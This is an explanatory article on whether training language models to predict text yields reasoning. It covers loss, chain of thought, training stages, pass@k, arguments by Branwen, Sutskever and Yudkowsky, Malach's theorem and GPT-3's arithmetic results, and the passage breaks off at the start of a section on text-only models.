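# Does predicting text produce reasoning, and is that reasoning the capability that matters most for AI safety?

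## What is next-token prediction, and what would it mean for reasoning to come from it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by first training a network to do this on trillions of words, then training it on several other tasks. Since OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers have disputed where the abilities of these systems come from. Some think that learning to predict text well enough already produces reasoning. Others credit the later training, suspect that the models rely more on recall than on reasoning, or expect a system trained only on text to lack something essential. Some also argue that safety researchers should study this reasoning more than vision or control of a robot body. People on different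 sides often mean different things by "prediction" and "reasoning", so the definitions matter more here than usual.

### Tokens and the loss

A token is a piece of text, about four characters of English or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A capital letter or a leading space can change how text is split, so "red" and "Red" may be different tokens. Developers fix the vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can use, before training. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

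Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for" to show what the network outputs. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training then needs a measure of how wrong this was. The usual one is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

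loss = −log p(true next token)

The loss is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that" (using natural logarithms). It would be zero if the model were certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability the model gives that token approaches zero. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next.

Here is a whole sentence, "Two plus three is five", with invented probabilities:

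| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | plus | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Two plus | three | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Two plus three | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Two plus three is | five | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 1.55. Training lowers that average by adjusting the network's weights in small steps over a vast number of sentences. A different network that cannot add might give "five" a probability of only 0.10. Its loss on the last token would be 2.30 and its average 2.07. The network that can add therefore has a lower loss, and some researchers argue that pushing the loss low enough forces a network to work out such answers. But most tokens in ordinary text are not the answers to sums, so learning to add lowers the average over a large body of text only slightly.

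Real losses are far from zero. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports them in bits per byte, which is the loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and divided by the length of the text in bytes. This allows comparison between models with different vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, scores 0.855 on text from before its training data ends. At four characters per token, that is about 3.4 bits per token, or a typical probability of one in eleven for the token that came next. On text from after that date, its score worsens to 1.214.

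### Writing one token at a time

To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass. The network converts every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text and transforms the result. After the last layer, the network uses the numbers at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and uses about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token. During training the network always receives the true preceding text, but in use its input includes its own earlier output, along with any mistakes in it.

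A language model has the same number of layers however hard the question is, which limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, it can carry out in a single pass. A person following a hundred instructions for rearranging five cups in a row could keep track by writing down the order after each instruction. A language model can do the same by writing intermediate results as tokens, which every later pass can read. These written steps are called a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each intermediate token to "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a memory carried from one step to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the point exact by showing that the network's depth bounds the number of serial steps when there is no chain, and that writing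 T steps raises the bound to T.

Theorems of this kind concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction on small transformers, the standard type of network for language models, using a problem much like the cups. Models that learned to write the running result solved lists of every length tried, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased this written work before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in sixty. Models that did not write the running result solved short lists but failed on long ones.

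They also erased the chains of larger open models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the AIME, an American school competition. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, and a finished chain often states the answer outright. It shows how heavily these models rely on their chains, but not that every network would need one.

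Chains of thought can be very long. The smaller gpt-oss model writes more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem at its highest effort setting. On the 2024 problems, without tools, it scores 42.1% at low effort and 92.1% at high effort, with the same weights. The limits on a single pass apply however a network was trained, and a model trained only on prediction can also write a chain of thought, without any reinforcement learning.

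### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including the data. The 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, scientific papers and code. Pretraining and the two shorter stages that complete the base model took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine.

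Mid-training is the second stage. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term "lacks a standard definition" and define it as a phase between pretraining and the final training that uses more specialised material, such as code and mathematics, mixed with general text. In their experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, mid-training on mathematics reduced the loss on school word problems, measured after fine-tuning, from 0.942 to 0.851. Mid-training on general instruction data did not change it.

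Mid-training usually keeps the same objective. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean and English model, describes 1,150 billion tokens of mid-training, all of it next-token prediction. About 80% of the text is machine-written, and much of that is worked solutions generated by other models. In the 100-billion-token mix for Olmo 3, roughly 58 billion tokens are synthetic, and about 8 billion are "thinking" traces, some from reasoning models such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. The term "base model" means a model trained only by next-token prediction, so it includes Olmo 3 Base, even though that model has already been trained on a great many machine-written solutions.

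Developers next train the model on examples of requests with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this step uses the same loss as pretraining. Many developers, including Olmo 3's, add a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the objective from matching the true next token to producing answers that earn a reward. The model writes whole answers, a program checks them (for example, by comparing the final number with the known one or by running the code), and training makes the tokens of rewarded answers more likely. One of the main disputes is whether this creates new reasoning or mostly makes existing reasoning more reliable. The training stages usually follow a set order, but *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) moves RL into mid-training.

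### pass@k

Because the program picks tokens at random, the same model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) has a made-up example with three problems that shows why the choice of k matters. Model A solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 per attempt. Model B solves them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Working out the formula gives:

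| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Model B | 13% | 67% | 99.8% |

Model A is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but Model B can solve all three problems if given enough attempts. For this reason, researchers who compare a base model with its RL-trained successor often measure success both on a single attempt and over many attempts.

In practice p is unknown. Testers draw n attempts, count the c that succeed, and use the estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which is one minus the fraction of all k-attempt subsets of the n that contain no success. With ten attempts and two successes, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 as p in the simpler formula would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The attempts must be independent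 draws from the model for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

A high pass@k can also overstate a model's ability, because the measure counts a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would pass about 12% of the problems at k = 128.

### A definition of reasoning that leaves the dispute open

Reasoning here means reaching an answer by combining several steps or facts, where the answer could not simply be looked up. The steps can be written out or happen inside the network, and they need not resemble human thought. This definition is more useful than those that settle the question in advance. Requiring consciousness or the explicit application of logical rules would rule out language models without any test, while requiring only a high score on a mathematics benchmark would set a standard they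 met some time ago.

The definition can be made measurable, at least on a small scale. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations in its diagram. In one experiment, they pretrained small models on problems with two to ten operations, then tested them on problems with up to twenty. In others, they kept the structure and changed the story, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, to rule out lucky guesses.

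Since the researchers made all the training text themselves, they know that the longer problems were not in it. It is much harder to establish that an answer could not be looked up when a model was trained on trillions of tokens from the web, and much of the argument over reasoning and recall is about this. Extending a familiar kind of problem from ten steps to fourteen is probably a limited sort of reasoning, as a sceptic may object, but the two sides can agree about what happened.

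### Three claims in one sentence

"Reasoning comes from predicting text" can mean that a model can learn to reason from text alone, without images, sound or a body. It can also mean that training the model only to predict is enough, without rewards, or that human-written text is enough, without machine-written solutions. People often treat these claims as one, but evidence for one need not support the others.

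OpenAI, for example, pretrained gpt-oss on a text-only dataset and then applied RL to its chains of thought. The larger model scores 92.5% on the 2025 AIME without tools, which is good evidence that text is enough data for competition mathematics. Because the model was also trained with rewards, its score is not evidence that prediction is enough as the objective. A model trained purely by prediction on text and video together could support the claim about the objective, but it would leave open whether text alone would have been enough.

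Olmo 3 Base illustrates the difference between a model's training objective and the source of its training text. It learned everything it can do by prediction, but some of the text it predicted came from reasoning models already trained with RL, so RL can influence a model that was never trained with it. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further, replacing the separate training stages with a single stage on a fully synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A strong model trained that way would provide little evidence about whether human writing is enough to produce reasoning.

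Testing that last claim requires a model trained without machine-written text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes close with a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Given a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts per problem, the models trained on old text solved a few programming problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus.

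The weak result does not refute the claim, because the training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raises the figure to 70%. The filter also missed some later text, and the model knows a little about the Second World War. The chat version is a worse test than the base model, because its makers used Claude to judge its answers and converse with it during training.

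## Why would predicting text require reasoning?

A network that can add predicts the last word of "Two plus three is five" better than one that can't. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen generalizes from cases like this. What people write depends on causes, logic, history and what other people are thinking. A network learns the easy regularities of text first, and more and more of its remaining errors are ones it can fix only by understanding these influences. Branwen argues that if training keeps lowering the loss, the network has to acquire that understanding.

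The essay gives rough figures, in bits per character, for the order of learning. A prediction that gives the right character a probability of one half has a loss of one bit.

| What the network has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all 256 possible bytes equally likely) | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3–4 |
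| Which words appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | just under 3 |
| Word order, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" | about 2 |
| Pronouns, genre, a few human-sounding sentences in a row | 1–2 |
| Human performance, for comparison | about 0.7 |

Branwen took these numbers from watching small character-level networks train and offers them only as illustrations. By his estimate, a network whose sentences are just starting to make sense has covered about six of the 7.3 bits between random guessing and human performance. Most of what anyone would call reasoning has to be learned in the remaining 1.3 bits or so.

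Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader would notice a "he" in place of "she". A network that picks between the two at random loses one bit on the pronoun, but always getting it right reduces the average loss over the sentence's 73 characters by only about 0.014 bits per character. Branwen puts it at under 0.02. Subtler mistakes add far less to the loss, which is why Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest". A story in which someone is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, with no explanation, may increase the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

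A network could also lower its loss by memorising. Branwen thinks it would memorise at first, because it can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general procedure for addition takes up. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and far more with longer numbers. As the training text grows, the table of stored sums gets too big or misses too many cases, and the general procedure predicts better for the space it takes up. Without this step, the argument would show only that reasoning is useful for prediction, and a network might still never learn it.

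### How small the reward is

Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires a deduction, and that being able to make it raises the probability a network gives the right token from 0.5 to 0.95. The loss on that token falls by 0.926 bits, from 1 to 0.074, which is about 0.0009 bits per token when averaged over all 1,000.

For comparison, the small Llama model mentioned earlier has a loss of about 3.4 bits per token. In the formula Branwen uses for GPT-3, loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.048, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 10%. About 1% more compute would lower the average loss as much as learning the deduction does, so someone watching only the average could not tell whether a network had learned to deduce or had trained a little longer.

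The amount of text matters because there are many kinds of deduction. If those tokens were spread evenly over 10,000 kinds (an invented number), each kind would appear once in ten million tokens. A training set of ten billion tokens would contain 1,000 examples of each, while the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would contain 550,000. The network's size matters too. A small network reduces its prediction error more by using its limited capacity for common phrases and facts than for a rare deduction, so it may never learn the deduction, however long it trains.

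Branwen also guesses that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a human when predicting text. If so, closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. Branwen calls this extrapolation irresponsible, and it assumes no improvement in methods or data. The estimate is for matching people on text in general. A particular skill can appear much earlier, once the network has enough examples of it and enough capacity to learn it.

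### Human guessing and compression

The human figure goes back to *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to measure the entropy of English. This is the average uncertainty per letter, in bits, that remains for the best possible predictor. If all 26 letters were equally likely, it would be 4.7 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers the estimate to 4.14, pairs of letters to 3.56, triples to about 3.3, and word frequencies to 2.62. Tables of longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon relied on a person's extensive knowledge of English instead.

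The subject read part of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next letter, trying again until the guess was right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon replaced each letter with the number of guesses it had taken, which turns the text into a string made up mostly of 1s. That string contains all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to recover every letter. If q₁ is the share of letters guessed first time, q₂ the share guessed second time and so on, the entropy can be at most

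−(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

This gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter, and a related formula gave a lower bound of 0.6. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error.

Branwen's 0.7 is near the bottom of that range. A later study, *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, estimated a range of 0.678 to 1.431 and concluded that the true value is probably below 1.1. The 0.4-bit difference between 0.7 and 1.1 is about as large as the gap between model and human that Branwen asks the reader to explain. It is therefore quite uncertain how much is left to learn beyond the early stages and at what loss a network would match a person.

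The twin example also shows why prediction and compression are the same task. Two copies of a language model can take the place of the twins, and a suitable code then stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. That number is also the model's loss on the token, so adding up the losses gives the size of the compressed file. At the Llama model's 0.855 bits per byte, a book of a million characters shrinks from a megabyte to about 107 kilobytes, not counting the model.

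Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, based his case mainly on compression in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that to compress data really well, a network "must extract all the hidden secrets" in it. In his view, text is a projection of the world, so compressing it well requires representing the process that produced it. His example is a long detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is". To predict the next word better, a network has to follow the plot better.

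The novel illustrates both the argument and its difficulty. With eight equally likely suspects, naming the murderer saves three bits, which in a novel of 500,000 characters is six millionths of a bit per character. A network can also save some of those bits without deducing the answer, for example by learning that the murderer is rarely the first suspect, or by having seen a discussion of the book that gives away the ending. Good compression requires the network to find regularities, but a regularity can be a deduction, a genre convention or a memorised fact. Sutskever himself said in that conversation that reasoning was not yet at the level of the models' other capabilities and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

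### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023) that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A network trained on human text could therefore become more capable than the people who wrote it, contrary to a common objection. For example, someone can multiply two primes, such as 89 and 97, and write the product followed by the primes: "8,633, 89, 97". Writing this line takes one multiplication, but predicting its second number means factoring 8,633, and nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two large enough primes. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, but a predictor would have to work that out in advance. People also spend days writing text that the network must predict with a fixed number of layers per token.

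An imitator only needs to produce something plausible, whereas a predictor gets a lower loss by correctly predicting what a particular writer will put next, including the writer's mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that this task can require more than human intelligence. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever likewise challenged the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance.

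In several replies to Yudkowsky's post, commenters accept this conclusion but not everything he draws from it. He had also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being a human. One critic replied that human brains predict too, and that perfectly predicting what reaches the retina would be an equally unlimited task. The critic also pointed out that an objective can reward the impossible. For example, people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. A network with limited capacity would do better to ignore lists of random numbers and people's random slips. Another commenter saw no reason to expect near-perfect prediction from networks of realistic size trained on realistic amounts of data.

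Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the idea of a human ceiling, and the replies do not refute that argument. The loss keeps rewarding better inference after a network reaches human level. But the example of the primes also shows that the loss can reward a skill that no amount of training will produce, so the argument can't be used to predict how capable a real network will become.

### Where training might stop

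Branwen raised much the same doubt in an essay, calling the pretraining argument "logically impeccable" but too much like a magic trick. Many methods in computer science would solve every problem if run on a computer larger than the universe, and next-token prediction could have been another. Logical reasoning might leave such a faint trace in text that a network would need more text than exists to learn it. Networks might have to be impossibly large, or their design might be wrong for abstraction, so that they stop improving early. Or they might keep lowering their loss by absorbing more facts and phrases without ever learning to reason.

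Branwen took GPT-3's success as evidence that these obstacles could be overcome. The last worry is the hardest to dismiss because the loss is an average, so a network can make up in one place for what it misses in another. Branwen asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicts every string as well as a person does, but that is a much stricter condition than matching a person's average. A network that has memorized far more names, dates and stock phrases than any person can match the human average and still fail at many deductions a person would make. The small Llama model's 0.855 bits per byte is within Shannon's range for people, but this doesn't show that the model reasons as well as a person. The comparison is also loose, because the texts differ and Shannon left out punctuation and capital letters.

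Sutskever has since said, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's second *Ilya Sutskever* interview (2025), that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called this a very fundamental problem. He placed the age of scaling between 2020 and 2025 and expected an age of research to follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This view is compatible with thinking that prediction teaches a network about the world, but it gives a reason to doubt that a falling loss alone will produce human-like understanding.

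### What next-token learners can learn in principle

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even very simple text predictors have almost no built-in limit, provided that the training text contains the right intermediate steps. The predictors in the proof are linear, which means they choose the next token using a weighted sum of the tokens so far.

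A linear rule famously cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. It becomes easy if the model may write down one extra token, c, before the answer:

- c is 1 if a + b is at least 2, and otherwise 0
- the answer is 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and otherwise 0

Both lines are linear rules, and the second can use the token that the first produced. Chains of such steps can reproduce any circuit built from threshold rules, using one token per rule, and these circuits can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Malach shows that for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor will efficiently learn a good approximation.

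The training texts have to include the intermediate steps. Malach introduces length complexity, a measure of how many intermediate tokens a task needs. One of his example tasks is determining whether a hidden selection of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Training by the usual small adjustments on inputs and answers alone takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. If the texts also include a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently. More complex predictors can learn with fewer intermediate tokens than simpler ones of the same type, but training them may take exponentially more computation.

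Malach also trained a simple network of 775 million parameters, without the attention layers that transformers use, to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that spelled out the whole procedure. The network got 96.9% of answers exactly right on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, which had no such training. A much smaller transformer trained on the same worked steps did worse than the simple network, so the steps seem to have mattered more here than the type of network.

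The theorem answers the worry that next-token prediction is too weak a method, but it relies on training data that spells out the steps of a computation. People can usually write out every step only if they already know how to do the computation. Textbooks, proofs and forum answers contain some worked steps, but writers leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary text contains enough worked steps.

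Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, showed that a model can do without complete worked solutions if its training text covers the separate links. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two associations that it has seen often. In general, if A affects C only through B, then

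P(C given A) = Σ P(C given B) × P(B given A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose that A makes B 90% likely, and that C has a probability of 0.8 with B and 0.1 without it. The chance of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. Nobody needs to have seen A and C together to work this out.

Researchers tested the idea on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. They trained a small transformer to predict the next token in samples that each covered only a few neighbouring variables, so that certain pairs never appeared together. When the model had to estimate one variable in such a pair directly from the other, its answer tended towards the variable's overall frequency, as if it had ignored the other variable. When it could first generate other variables of its own choosing, its estimates came very close to the true probabilities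 after about 120 million training tokens. A model that saw nearly all the variables at once, including the pairs withheld from the first model, needed over three times as much training to do as well by answering directly.

The intermediate steps helped only when the samples grouped variables that influenced each other. They brought no substantial benefit when every sample covered almost all the variables, and they failed when the samples grouped unrelated variables, because the model then had no reliable links to chain together. Real text mostly meets this condition, since documents tend to be about closely related things. The experiment is also a clear example of reasoning in the sense used here, because the model combined facts to reach an answer that was not in its training data, and it learned to do this without any rewards. But the worlds were simple, and the researchers had selected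 strong dependencies, so the result establishes a mechanism without showing how much of a large model's reasoning it explains.

### Every token, or only the answer?

Few tokens in text require deduction, but training a model to predict all of them can still teach deduction better than training only on those that do. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2025) compared the two approaches on question-and-answer datasets. Models with the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 design were trained from scratch to predict either every token, including those of the question, or only the answer. In one test, PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of made-up facts, so guessing scores 50%. The model trained only on answers improved quickly but then stuck at about 80%, while the one trained on every token improved more slowly and reached 100%.

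The difference also appeared on questions not seen in training. On one-step problems, the model trained on every token scored nearly 100% and the model trained only on answers scored about 70%, though both struggled with two-step problems. In another version, the test repeated questions from training but changed the facts so that the answer flipped. The answer-only model did well at first, then got worse as it began to memorise which answer went with which question. Results were mixed on text classification, which needs less reasoning.

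Lin and colleagues think the unpredictable tokens act as noise that makes memorising harder. Predicting the facts and questions may also teach the network things about names and properties that it can use in its answers. The researchers found that a model trained first on everything except the answers, and then only on the answers, also reached 100%, which fits both explanations.

In another task, they surrounded the important tokens with random filler and found that the filler influenced the network's weights much less once the network had learned how it was distributed. The tiny share of the average loss that comes from deductions may therefore understate their training signal, because purely random tokens soon have much less effect on the weights. This helps less with ordinary text, where there is nearly always another name or fact to learn.

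These results come from small models and artificial tasks, but they are evidence against the worry that predicting every token must distract a network from reasoning. The advantage seems limited to early training. When Lin and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2, training on the answers alone was much faster, and predicting every token had almost no advantage.

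## What did models trained on text turn out to be able to do?

In 2020, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got most four-digit sums wrong. Six years later, language models were solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The older results are in some ways more informative, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, without rewards or images, whereas the leading models of 2026 have had much other training.

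### GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in its largest version, on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). To test it on a task, researchers wrote a prompt containing several solved examples and then a new question, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" This is few-shot prompting. The weights do not change, so anything the model picks up from the examples lasts only as long as they stay in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives its accuracy on 2,000 random problems of each kind:

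| Task | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 21.3% |

OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. They looked for only two ways of writing each problem, so they would have missed a sum set out in a table. But GPT-3's mistakes often came from not carrying a 1, which looks more like a badly learned procedure than a faulty memory.

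The procedure worked poorly on longer numbers. If GPT-3 had been equally likely to get every digit right, its 80.2% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 93% per digit and 69% on five-digit sums, but it solved only about 10% of the five-digit sums. Part of the problem was the vocabulary, which splits long numbers into pieces in unpredictable ways, as the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains. Accuracy also depended on how common the numbers were in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, a pair that people often type, but did poorly on most large numbers.

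*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, became remarkably accurate on four- and five-digit problems when researchers fine-tuned it to split numbers into digits before calculating. It did very poorly when they fine-tuned it without the splitting. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 did worse when its prompt demonstrated the splitting than when it didn't. A small model could therefore learn the procedure from enough training examples, but GPT-3 could not learn it from a few examples in its prompt.

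It did pick up some other procedures that way. OpenAI's researchers distorted 10,000 common words and asked GPT-3 to restore them:

| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove characters inserted between the letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Rotate the letters back ("lyinevitab" to "inevitably") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
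| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Puzzles this artificial are probably rare in ordinary text, though the researchers could not be certain, so the gains suggest that GPT-3 inferred the rules from the examples. The puzzles also required information about spelling, which is hard to learn for a network that takes in tokens instead of letters. The skill was uneven, since GPT-3 failed completely on reversed words. On analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2% when given examples. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing would score 20%.

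### Letting the model write out its steps

In these arithmetic tests GPT-3 had to answer straight away. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried prompts with examples that spelled out the intermediate steps before each answer, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from about 18% to 57%. PaLM was a base model and its weights were the same in both tests, so it had already learned to solve many of these problems by predicting text. Earlier tests hadn't revealed this because the model had to answer immediately. Other researchers soon found that models could do fairly well without examples if the prompt included "Let's think step by step", as *Dive into Deep Learning* recounts.

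Competition mathematics was much harder. In 2021, even fine-tuned language models scored below 10% on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school competitions, according to *Language Model Behavior*. Google then trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, still using next-token prediction, a step that would now be called mid-training. The resulting model, Minerva, solved about 34% of the MATH problems, compared with 9% for PaLM. Minerva's score rose to about 50% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each problem.

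Minerva is some of the better evidence that training a model only to predict text can produce reasoning. Google trained it on text without using rewards, and in 2022 the web still had little machine-written mathematics. The improvement also came without a larger network. But Minerva failed on at least half of the problems, and its training text included a great many worked solutions, which Malach's theorem about next-token predictors suggests would help.

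Several open language models tended to acquire math skills during pretraining in roughly the order schools teach them, even though the training text came in random order. Researchers tracked this using newly generated problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, the American school curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. The order may arise because later skills build on earlier ones, as long multiplication builds on addition, or because simple arithmetic is more common in text, so models get more practice at it. The researchers also found that instruction tuning improved some skills and damaged others, so a chatbot can be worse at some kinds of problem than the base model it came from.

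### Did abilities appear suddenly?

The second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only half the time and scored below 10% on every other arithmetic task. The largest model, about 13 times bigger, usually got three-digit problems right. Chain-of-thought prompting similarly helped the biggest models a lot and small ones little or not at all. In another 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called these abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them, small models don't, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. If that is right, developers may not be able to predict what their next model can do.

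Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and that one mistake spoils the answer:

| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
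| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from 8.0 to 9.5 correct steps can appear to jump from failing nearly nine times in ten to succeeding more often than not if only its final answer is marked. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from models in the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, much of the apparent jump became gradual improvement.

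The same calculation fits GPT-3's three-digit sums reasonably well. The 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10%, which implies that it got fewer than 46% of digits right, compared with about 93% for the largest model. Accuracy per digit at least doubled, but the improvement may well have been gradual over a thirteenfold increase in size. But all-or-nothing scoring does not always produce a jump. Performance on the word puzzles mostly rose smoothly with model size, even though GPT-3 had to produce the right word.

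Schaeffer's argument is a convincing reason not to treat a sharp curve as evidence of a sudden change inside the network. But it makes forecasting easier only if researchers know in advance which steps to measure. For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, since one false step invalidates a proof. The independence assumption also does not hold for newer models, which can correct earlier mistakes in a long chain of thought.

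### Models that still read only text

By mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The leading companies' models accept images as well as text, so it is hard to tell what text contributed. That is easier to judge in some strong models with public weights.

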